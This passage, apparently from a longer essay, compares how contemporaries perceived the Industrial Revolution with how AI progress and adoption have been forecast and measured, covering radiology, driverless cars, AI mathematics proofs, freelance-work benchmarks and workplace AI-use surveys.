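Foreign visitors often noticed more than the British did. Riello and O'Brien used about 70 travel accounts, mostly from between 1815 and the Great Exhibition of 1851. Alexis de Tocqueville, approaching Manchester, saw thirty or forty factories rising on the hilltops, and another visitor compared factory chimneys to Egyptian obelisks. Visitors could compare Manchester with a town they had left a few weeks before, without having to rely on memories of its past as residents did. But many of these travellers had chosen to tour industrial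 sites, so they probably expected to see something new. The French economist Michel Chevalier complained that they admired the ships and chimneys and never asked how England had come to have them.

### How the Industrial Revolution got its name

The term "industrial revolution" came into English from the Continent. Coleman (1989), in *Myth, history and the Industrial Revolution*, finds it in French writing of the 1820s and 1830s, which compared the new machines with France's political revolutions. In 1837 the economist Adolphe Blanqui wrote that the industrial revolution had taken possession of England. Friedrich Engels had come to Manchester to work for his father's firm. In *The Condition of the Working Class in England*, published in German in 1845, he argued that the industrial revolution mattered as much to England as the political revolution had to France.

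British writers hardly used the term for another forty years. In 1848 Mill mentioned in passing that foreign trade sometimes brought about "a complete industrial revolution", and in later editions he weakened this to "a sort of industrial revolution". Arnold Toynbee, who taught at Oxford, made the term familiar in English through lectures he gave in 1881 and 1882, which came out as a book in 1884, after his death. Engels's book did not appear in English until 1887. By then, on Rostow's dates, Britain's take-off had been over for more than eighty years.

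The delay in naming the Industrial Revolution is weak evidence that people had failed to notice it. Coleman points out that the word "revolution" reminded English readers of the violence in France, and that "industry" still usually meant hard work. Edward Baines, who wrote a history of the cotton trade in 1835, said the textile inventions had caused as great a revolution in manufactures as printing had in literature, which is nearly the same idea without the name. Still, a name probably helped people see separate changes as parts of one event. Without it, someone could know about the canals, the mills and the growth of Leeds and think they were unrelated.

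### What later historians saw in it

Historians kept reinterpreting the Industrial Revolution after it was named. Cannadine (1984) argues in *The present and the past in the English industrial revolution 1880-1980* that each generation of historians has seen its own economic concerns in it. The table uses Cannadine's four groups.

| When historians were writing | What concerned people at the time | How historians described the Industrial Revolution |
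|---|---|---|
| 1880s to early 1920s | Poverty and social surveys | A disaster for ordinary people |
| Mid-1920s to early 1950s | War and economic fluctuations | A series of booms and slumps |
| Mid-1950s to early 1970s | Post-war prosperity and the development of poor countries | The first case of economic growth |
| From 1974 | Growth that was harder to achieve and less attractive | A slower, less spectacular evolution |

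The slow-growth view belongs to the last group, which is awkward for anyone who accepts it. Harley and Crafts published their revisions in 1982 and 1985, after a decade of disappointing growth in rich countries. But the revisions can be right whatever prompted them, and they depend on specific corrections that other people can check, such as the weight of cotton in the index. During and after the American productivity boom of the late 1990s, economic historians also kept finding that growth in the Industrial Revolution had been slow, although the finding should have faded by then if it had only reflected the mood of the 1970s.

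Coleman had a different complaint about the new figures. He thought historians who used only statistics were ignoring what people at the time believed, even though those beliefs had guided much of what people did. This is a fair criticism of a history that aims to be complete, but it doesn't affect the growth rates.

People who expect AI to transform the economy within a few years may now prefer accounts of a sudden Industrial Revolution, and those who expect little from AI may prefer accounts of a slow one.

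### How many years of figures it would have taken

Nobody in the eighteenth century measured national output every year. Even with perfect annual figures, people would have taken a long time to notice that growth had risen, because the variation between good and bad years would have hidden the trend.

Suppose that annual growth swings around its average with a standard deviation of *σ* percentage points, and that one year's swing does not affect the next. The average over *n* years then has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of

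*σ* / √*n*

Growth in output per head rose from 0.07% a year in 1252–1652 to 1.02% in 1850–1913, an increase of 0.95 points. By a common rule of thumb, a change is detectable once it is twice the standard error, so here the standard error has to fall to 0.475 points. If the standard deviation of annual growth, *σ*, is 4 points, this takes (4 / 0.475)<sup>2</sup>, or about 71 years. The 4 is only an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on it, ranging from about 18 years if *σ* is 2 points to about 160 if it is 6.

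This calculation assumes that output lost in a bad year never comes back, but much of it does, since a normal harvest usually follows a poor one. If output always returned to its trend, the error would shrink in proportion to *n* instead of √*n*, and nine years of figures would be enough. But the calculation also assumes that growth jumped to its Victorian rate all at once. A gradual rise takes much longer to detect, because growth is at first barely above its old rate.

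| How growth rises by 0.95 points | If lost output always returns | If lost output never returns |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 9 years | 71 years |
| Evenly from 1652 to 1850 | about 58 years | more than 200 years |

*Years of annual figures needed, with swings of 4 points.*

The truth was probably between the two columns, and the second row is closer to what happened in Britain. Even a statistician who knew exactly what the old growth rate was and when to start counting might have needed several generations of data to detect the change.

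The same problem affects AI. Suppose AI raised a rich country's growth from 2% to 2.5% a year, and annual growth had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The change would take between 8 and 64 years to detect, depending on how much of the output lost in recessions the economy later recovered.

Observers can detect change sooner in a single industry if it is changing much faster than the economy. Cotton output grew about 7% a year between 1770 and 1815. If people were used to 2% growth, they could have detected the rise of 5 percentage points within 16 years, even if growth swung by 10 points and lost output was never recovered. This is another reason a count of spindles was more useful in 1790 than a national growth rate would have been.

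### Misjudging compound growth

People also tend to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. In a 1975 study, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people series of numbers, such as an index of pollution, and asked them to predict later values. One series ran 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five years. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so after five more years the index should be about 22,000. In experiments like this, two thirds of the participants commonly gave less than a tenth of the correct answer. Telling people about exponential growth beforehand did not improve their predictions, and people who dealt with growth in their daily lives did no better.

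The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman found a related mistake in household finance. Their 2009 article used American surveys in which people estimated how much they would repay in total on $1,000 of furniture bought in twelve monthly instalments, and what interest rate this implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 may say 20%, but the true annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only at the start. Nearly everyone underestimated the rate. Households that made larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman controlled for many other differences between them. The question is an imperfect test of exponential growth bias, though, since people can get it wrong by forgetting that the debt shrinks each month.

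The tendency to underestimate compound growth cannot explain why people in 1800 failed to notice national growth. At 0.35% a year, income rises 19% in fifty years with compounding and 17.5% without, a difference too small for anyone to have felt. This bias does not explain Malthus's mistake either. He understood well how quickly a population could compound, but was wrong about how much the economy could produce.

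The bias matters more when something grows fast. Someone in 1770 who expected British cotton output to rise each year by 7% of its 1770 level would have predicted about a fourfold increase by 1815. Output actually grew about 21-fold. People today could make the same mistake about AI capabilities or computing power if these double every year or so, but they are less likely to make it about AI's effect on national output, which has grown slowly so far.

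In the experiments, the correct answer was always that growth would continue at the same rate. Outside the laboratory, growth often slows, so a low guess may be sensible. Someone in 1815 who expected cotton to keep growing 7% a year for another century would have predicted a more than 800-fold increase, far above what happened.

### When the unusual becomes normal

To notice a slow change, people also have to remember what things were like before it. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named one such failure of memory "shifting baseline syndrome". He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures losses from there. A huge decline over a century can then look like several modest ones. Pauly mentioned a colleague's grandfather who, in the 1920s, was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that got tangled in his mackerel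 nets off Denmark. By 1995 the tuna had largely gone from those waters.

Pauly's article was a short essay based on anecdotes. Moore, Obradovich and Lehner (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, found a similar effect in a large dataset. They used more than two billion Twitter posts to measure how often people in each county of the mainland United States wrote about the weather each week. People posted more when the temperature was unusual for the place and season, but less if they had experienced similar temperatures in recent years. Their sense of normal weather seemed to be based on the weather about two to eight years earlier.

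Extreme temperatures continued to make posts more negative even after people had stopped mentioning the weather. This suggests that people had got used to the heat or cold without minding it any less. Moore and colleagues then applied this moving baseline of what people consider normal to climate projections. Temperatures rise a great deal over the twenty-first century, but their difference from the baseline stays close to zero.

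The study measures what people choose to mention, which may differ from what they would say if asked directly. It also infers how the baseline moves by comparing places with different recent weather, rather than by following the same people for decades.

The finding probably applies in part to technology. If people talk less about AI, for example, they may just have got used to it. But technology leaves more reminders than weather does. Most people cannot recall the temperature in a particular March twenty years ago, but they may still own the phone they had then. They are also likely to remember a loss. In the replies that the commission on poor relief published in 1834, some parishes mentioned the end of hand spinning without being asked, decades after it had begun to disappear. A gradual improvement, such as slightly cheaper cloth every year, is probably easier to forget.

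### Seeing breaks that are not there

Presentation can also make the same gradual change look larger or smaller. Liu, Snell and colleagues, in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, told 799 people about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where residents skated. Half saw a graph of average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019, and the others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers made the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends.

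People who saw the lake graph rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 on average on a scale of 1 to 10, compared with 6.6 for people who saw temperatures. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more than the other group did, although they had seen no temperatures. In a second experiment, with records from five real lakes, the average ratings were 7.8 for the lake group and 6.7 for the temperature group.

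A third experiment helps to explain the difference. Liu and colleagues asked 398 people whether they could see a point where the pattern in a graph changed. None of the graphs had one, because the underlying trend was steady, but 73% of those who saw the lake graph and 56% of those who saw temperatures said there was one. In both groups, people who thought they saw a break rated the impact of climate change higher.

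The researchers also built a statistical model to detect breaks as efficiently as possible, and it made the same mistake. Suppose a lake freezes in nine of the first ten winters and three of the last ten. A sudden change in the odds of freezing is a simple explanation. With temperature data, ordinary variation between warm and cold years can explain much of the same shift, so there is less reason to infer a break.

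People often learn about technology in yes-or-no form, such as whether a parish has spinning work or whether an AI model passed an exam. Steady progress may look more sudden in a list of exams that AI has passed than in a graph of its scores. This is a guess based on experiments about lakes, where the effect was only about one point on a ten-point scale. More than half of the people who saw temperatures also reported a break that did not exist, which is at least as important.

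The same tendency can make slow change look faster and more certain in hindsight. Histories of the Industrial Revolution often rely on dates such as Watt's patent in 1769 and the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in 1830, which makes it easy to forget how little changed in most places between them. Knowing an outcome can also make it seem to have been more likely. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. He told different groups that it had ended in different ways, and asked how likely each ending had been. People who had heard an ending generally rated it as more likely than people who had heard none.

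Wrigley sees a similar mistake in the idea of a take-off. Historians who use it tend to assume that once growth had accelerated, it would naturally continue, even though all past experience suggested that it would stop.

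## Radiologists, driverless cars and mathematics: forecasts that were too fast or too slow

Forecasts recorded at the time show what people expected from a technology without the distortion of hindsight. AI researchers have made many, and in some of the best-known they wrongly predicted a transformation within about five years. In mathematics, skilled forecasters made the opposite mistake and gave low probabilities to results that AI soon produced.

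### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years. He allowed that it might take ten, according to a longer quotation in the Australian magazine Inside Story. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls no objection from the two other AI researchers on stage.

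Hinton had some reason to be confident. By 2015 the best image-recognition systems made fewer mistakes than a person on a standard test of labelling photographs. Late in 2016 a Google team reported in the medical journal *JAMA* that its system could detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina about as well as eye specialists. But each of these systems did one narrow job with one kind of picture. A radiologist looking at a chest scan may find any of dozens of problems, including some that the patient's doctor never asked about.

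Gans separates Hinton's prediction about what AI would be able to do from the advice to stop training radiologists. The advice also assumed that hospitals would need fewer radiologists once software could read scans well. So far, most have needed more. *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026) cites a report that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, increased its radiology staff by 55% in a decade. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). The US government projects that employment in radiology will grow 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

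O'Donnell and Jones put the San Francisco Bay Area's shortage of imaging technologists at 600 in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (November 2026). Technologists run the scanners but do not interpret the images, so the shortage shows strong demand for scans but is only indirect evidence of demand for radiologists.

Radiologists do use AI. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that detect abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent scans to the front of the queue, and some that draft a preliminary interpretation. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) reports that one Mayo radiologist helped develop a tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image.

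Other tools can slow radiologists down. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can do this because someone has to check which of its detections are real. Suppose 10 of 1,000 head scans show bleeding, and the software flags nine of them along with 5% of the healthy scans. The radiologist then has about 59 flagged scans to check, of which about 50 are false alarms, and still has to look at the rest in case the software missed something.

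Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. Deena Mousa, in a 2025 essay for the magazine *Works in Progress*, cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on tasks such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI halved the time spent on interpretation and changed nothing else, each radiologist could handle about 22% more scans. A hospital with the same number of scans could then manage with 18% fewer radiologists, but one whose scans had increased by 22% would need as many as before. CNN's experts think an ageing population and more use of imaging in diagnosis have raised demand. As with the handloom weavers, a machine that speeds up one step can leave plenty of work in the others.

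Automation has cut jobs where the work was more uniform. The Chinese company iKang runs more than 150 clinics for preventive check-ups and interprets 7 to 8 million images a year. Gong and colleagues found that the company reduced its number of radiologists after giving AI the first reading of each image. Check-ups produce largely routine images of healthy people, while the Mayo Clinic sees many patients whose illness is hard to identify. This probably explains much of the contrast between the two. It also suggests that Hinton's forecast was closer to right about junior doctors who do the first reading than about the whole profession.

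The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that Hinton now says he focused too much on image analysis and that his forecast was too early, though he still thinks the general direction was right. An American radiologist trains for at least nine years after college, so if medical schools had followed his advice in 2016, hospitals would be short of new radiologists about now.

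### Driverless cars

Carmakers and technology companies made bolder promises than Hinton's, because they gave dates for products. In August 2016 Ford said it would have a car with no steering wheel or pedals in commercial ride services by 2021. The next month John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that driverless cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In October 2016 Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

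None of this happened on time. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened a service without safety drivers to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. Ford shut down its driverless-car venture in 2022.

Impressive demonstrations had come much earlier. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon University minivan steered itself for about 98% of a trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while two researchers worked the pedals. But a successful drive is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A car that makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles on average will complete a 20-mile demonstration without one 98% of the time. An American who drove the same car 12,000 miles a year could expect twelve such mistakes in that time. Human drivers in the United States have a crash serious enough for a police report about once every 500,000 miles.

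Those remaining mistakes are hard to remove because they have so many different causes. Engineers use the term "long tail" for this huge number of situations that are each very rare, such as a mattress on the motorway or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. If a car handles 10,000 kinds of situation badly, and each comes up once in 10 million miles, the car will meet one of them every 1,000 miles. Fixing 1,000 of them would reduce the failure rate by only a tenth.

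Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's computer vision work for driving from 2017 to 2022, describes a "march of nines" in Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A system that works 90% of the time has its first nine, and Karpathy thinks each further nine (99%, 99.9% and so on) takes about as much work as the one before. The car in the example needs to become 500 times more reliable to match human drivers, which is nearly three more nines.

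Companies also have to find out whether the car is safe enough. In a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without killing anyone to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. If the death rate per mile is *r*, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3 / *r*. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven, so the fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to do that.

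Paid driverless services are growing quickly from a low base. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* estimates that driverless cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. In February 2026, Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

The institute surveys AI specialists alongside "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The median specialist expected driverless cars to have 7.3% of the ride-hailing market in 2027, which would mean tripling their share every year. The superforecaster Dan Mayland expected them to double their share every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. Mayland compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because a company has to build the cars and satisfy regulators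 in one city after another. But a small difference in the yearly growth rate makes a large difference after a few years, and Mayland may turn out to have been too cautious.

### Why fast forecasts are tempting

The people who made these forecasts had often seen a system work in a demonstration, on a route or a set of images that somebody had chosen. It was easy to underestimate how much work remained before a product could handle whatever its customers brought to it, because most of that work isn't visible during a good demonstration. Many of the forecasters also had a commercial interest in optimism. A carmaker that said "within five years" could attract investors and engineers, and faced only modest consequences later for being wrong.

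A job also looks easier to automate to someone who has never done it. Most people know that radiologists read scans and taxi drivers drive, but few could list what else either job involves. Hinton knew much more about image recognition than about how hospitals work.

People may also mistake the release of a product for the start of its effects. The first AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, went on sale around the beginning of 2025, and enthusiasts called 2025 the year of agents. Later that year, Karpathy told Patel that there was "some over-prediction going on in the industry" and that this would instead be the decade of agents, because the systems still lacked too many of the abilities they would need to replace an employee.

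Histories that list only inventors and years encourage the same mistake, because they leave out the years when a sound idea could not yet work without some other invention. Many accounts of modern AI begin with AlexNet's success at recognising images in 2012, but researchers had already worked on neural networks for decades. Karpathy remembers Hinton's neural networks from before then as a "niche little subject on the side". He also describes an attempt at OpenAI, years before ChatGPT, to train an agent to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It was far too early, because the agent pressed keys almost at random and earned rewards too rarely to learn. The approach became practical only once researchers could build it on top of a language model.

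### Simon, Good and Amara's law

Forecasts of this kind are almost as old as AI. In a 1958 article, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer did not beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man could do. In 1985 computers were still capable of only a small part of human work.

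Also in 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good gave a reason to expect a sudden change. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought people would more likely than not build the first ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

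The argument works only if each improvement makes the next one quicker. Suppose the first machine takes a year to design its successor, and each later machine needs half as long as the one before. The times are then 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and their total never exceeds two years, however many generations there are. If the design work instead gets harder slightly faster than the machines improve, so that each step takes 10% longer than the last, progress continues but slows down. Good's error about the date does not settle which of these cases is closer to the truth.

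People often explain such failures with Amara's law, the saying about short-run and long-run effects illustrated earlier by Etzler's promise of paradise within ten years. It is usually credited to Roy Amara, who headed the Institute for the Future, a Californian research group, in the 1970s and 1980s, but the idea is older. In *Libraries of the Future* (1965), the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider cited a "modern maxim" that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten.

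The law is hard to test because the short run has no defined length. It also has exceptions. People who expected supersonic airliners to replace ordinary ones were too optimistic about both the short run and the long run.

Systematic evidence gives Amara's law only partial support. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, by Highfill and Samuels, compared American firms' expectations of their own AI use six months ahead with their actual use. Adoption was at first slower than the firms expected, then briefly faster, and more recently about as expected. The initial overestimate fits Amara's law. A 2022 tournament fits it less well. Its 169 participants answered 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025, and according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they overestimated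 improvements in climate technology but underestimated progress in AI. Three years is surely the short run, in which Amara's law predicts overestimates for both technologies.

### Mathematics

Forecasters underestimated AI's mathematical ability in both 2021 and 2022. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score AI would achieve on MATH, a set of competition problems, by the middle of 2022. The median forecast was 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. Google DeepMind's system reached that standard in July 2025.

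They did no better with research mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, an extension of the sum

1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/4<sup>*s*</sup> + …

to complex numbers *s*. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only where the real part of *s* is 1/2. This limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. The Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, included it in 2000 among seven Millennium Prize problems, worth $1 million each.

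In a 2025 conversation between Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, one named the Riemann hypothesis as the sort of problem AI might solve by 2030, then added, "Maybe not that specific one". The other said they would "not be that surprised" if AI solved it within five years. Little more than a year later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis.

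Alpöge had worked with the company's model Claude, and the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Within a day, volunteers had compiled the code, confirmed that it proved the right statement and run the proof through several independent checkers. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the result as correct. Nobody can yet read the proof as an ordinary argument. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages.

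Even optimistic forecasters had expected this to take longer. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). Superforecasters had put the chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026 at 10%. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), OpenAI had announced a solution to another Millennium problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, on 8 September.

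Some of the published forecasts depended on when a proof would be formally accepted or published, as well as on when AI would find it. Specialists and superforecasters both gave about a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2030. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median specialist gave 60% by 2040. But the question counted a problem as solved only once the Clay institute had accepted the solution, which takes at least two years from publication. Mayland gave 2% for 2027 mainly for this reason. That forecast will probably turn out right, although AI solved two of the problems in 2026. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, but only 17 people contributed, and the question required an AI to work alone and a journal to publish the proof.

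Some of the surprise may also have had little to do with AI. Mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared privately months earlier. If it is correct, the hypothesis was about to be proved anyway, and Tao's date was also too late for a proof by human mathematicians.

Mayland's account of his own reasoning may explain why people expected a longer wait. The Millennium problems had been open for about a century on average, and mathematicians had solved one of them since 2000. That record is a sensible way to judge how hard the problems are for people, but Mayland recognised that it might be little help in judging how hard they are for a machine.

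Failed attempts also matter less in mathematics than in driving. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt. After 3,000 attempts, it has a 95% chance of having found at least one, and a checker can discard the failures with very little effort. A car that failed on even one trip in 1,000 would be too dangerous to sell. The volunteers needed a day to verify 17 million lines of proof, while Waymo's cars took until 2025 to drive their first 100 million miles without anyone at the wheel.

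### Capability, use and the exceptions

In the cases so far, people have expected AI to be in use sooner than it was and have underestimated what it would be able to do. Both mistakes come from assuming that capability and use advance together. People who see what AI can do may expect it to be in use soon, and people who see it change little in daily life may assume that its abilities are growing slowly too.

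The pattern has many exceptions, however.

| Forecast | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958: chess champion within ten years | Capability | Too fast by about 30 years |
| Simon, 1965: any human work within twenty years | Capability | Too fast |
| Musk, 2016: a Tesla drives itself across the country by the end of 2017 | Capability | Too fast |
| Demis Hassabis, early 2025: a Millennium problem in perhaps a year and a half | Capability | About right, though another company did it |
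| Forecasters in a survey for 2025: benchmark scores | Capability | About right |
| The same forecasters: AI companies' revenue | Use | Too slow |
| American firms: their own use of AI | Use | Too fast, then too slow, then about right |

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the results of the survey for 2025, which had more than 400 participants. Some of the project's staff, who expect rapid progress, overestimated scores on tests of programming and AI research. Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, which AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts as a miss.

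The early capability forecasts in the table were too fast, so people have not always underestimated what AI would be able to do. They seem to have begun underestimating it around 2021, when language models started to improve quickly, and mainly in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Regulation and the cost of building fleets held back driverless cars, but so did capability, since for years the cars could not handle enough rare situations. Their makers had overestimated an ability that people had seen only under good conditions.

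Most of the famous forecasts that were too fast came from company heads and prominent researchers, while most of those that were too slow came from panels whose members wanted to be accurate. People remember the fast forecasts because they failed so publicly. If panels had forecast robotaxis in 2016, they might have done much better than Ford.

Revenue is the most important exception, because customers pay for AI in order to use it. Sevilla and Edelman disagreed about how much human checking would remain, but one of them forecast that people would start using each new ability within a year or two of its release, and possibly within months. The same conversation included a forecast for the date of the Riemann proof that was closer than most.

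## Generative AI since 2022: how far and how fast it has spread

Use of AI has recently not kept up with its capabilities. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the best AI score on a test of paid freelance work rose from 2.5% to 41.3%. Over roughly the same period, the share of American employees who use AI at work rose by only about a fifth, and output per hour kept growing at close to its usual rate.

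### Capability: paid freelance projects

Most AI tests use short questions or single tasks that nobody would pay for separately. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, instead collected 240 complete projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for single jobs. Each project comes with a written brief, any files the freelancer needed and the finished work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, describe one project, which was to make a 3D model and five animations of earbuds from photographs. The projects took the professionals 29 hours on average, though half took less than 12, and the median price was $200.

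An AI agent receives the brief and files and works alone until it hands in a result. Three people compare the result with the professional's version and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The majority decides, and the agent's score is the share of projects that pass.

In the first round, the best of six agents produced passing work on about six of the 240 projects. Judges found nearly half of all the agents' results poor in quality and more than a third incomplete. In some cases, the agent made an eight-second video when the client had asked for an eight-minute one. The later scores in the table come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

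| Date | Best model or agent | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Better test conditions explain some of the rise. At first, agents had one hour for each project and little suitable software. By mid-2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised drafts. But models tested under the newer conditions scored from 6.3% to 15.8%, and in Anthropic's comparison the second-best model, after Fable 5.2, scored 21.3%. Better models therefore probably account for most of the rise.

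Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team, and every brief contained all the information the agent needed, so a score of 41.3% does not mean that AI could replace 41% of freelancers. Brand and Burnham argue that even AI with a very high score would change jobs more than it would remove them, because people would spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

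Checking could take up much of the time saved. A client who gave all 240 projects to Fable 5.2 would get about 99 acceptable results and 141 unacceptable ones, and would have to work out which were which. The judges needed only 11 minutes per project on average, but they could compare the work with a professional's version, which a client would not have. Software cannot yet do the checking. An AI judge tried by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of the work by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges passed only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed.

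Of the four dates, the index roughly measures the second, when a product works well enough to sell. That date differs from job to job. AI could make acceptable logos and sound effects in 2025, but in mid-2026 it still could not do acceptable work on many architectural and animation projects.

### Use: what counts as adoption

Every quarter, Bick, Blandin and Deming ask employed Americans aged 18 to 64, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" They publish the answers in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. Gallup surveys American employees on how often they use AI in their role. Its August 2026 figures are in *Artificial Intelligence*, and its earlier figures are in two articles by Andy Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*.

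| Share of American workers | August 2025 | February 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI for their job | 37% | 43% | 45% (May 2026) |
| Use AI at work at least a few times a year | 45% | 50% | 53% (August 2026) |
| Use it at least a few times a week | 23% | 28% | 32% (August 2026) |
| Use it daily | 10% | 13% | 16% (August 2026) |

Daily use of AI grew proportionally faster than occasional use, so part of AI's spread has come from existing users using it more often. Still, fewer than a third of the AI users Gallup surveyed use it daily.

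Surveys of businesses give much lower figures. According to Esposito and Zhang, the US Census Bureau found that 24% of businesses with employees were using AI in October 2026. The result depends heavily on how the question is worded. In October 2025, when the bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, the figure was 10%. The next month it asked about AI in any business function, and the figure rose to 17%.

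The Census figure also counts a two-person bakery and a national bank as one business each. If there were 90 firms with five employees and 10 with 200, and 15 of the small firms and nine of the large ones used AI, then 24% of firms would use it, but those firms would employ 77% of workers. In Gallup's August survey, 49% of employees said their organisation had integrated AI. Gallup also describes this as 49% of organisations, but the share of organisations is probably much lower, because a survey of employees counts large employers many times.

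For *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 and counted workers who used AI for work at least monthly. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) uses the same quarterly survey as Bick, Blandin and Deming, but also includes use outside work. Nordqvist's *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (2026) reports the quarterly survey's estimate of how many working hours involve AI, and the FRED Blog reports the survey's figures for use in the past week.

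| What the figure counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI for any purpose | 62% | St. Louis Fed |
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Gallup |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 45% | Bick and colleagues |
| Workers who use AI for work at least monthly | 45% | Lazer and colleagues |
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 39% | FRED Blog |
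| Businesses with employees that use AI | 24% | Esposito and Zhang |
| Employees who use AI daily | 16% | Gallup |
| Working hours that involve generative AI | 6.3% | Nordqvist |

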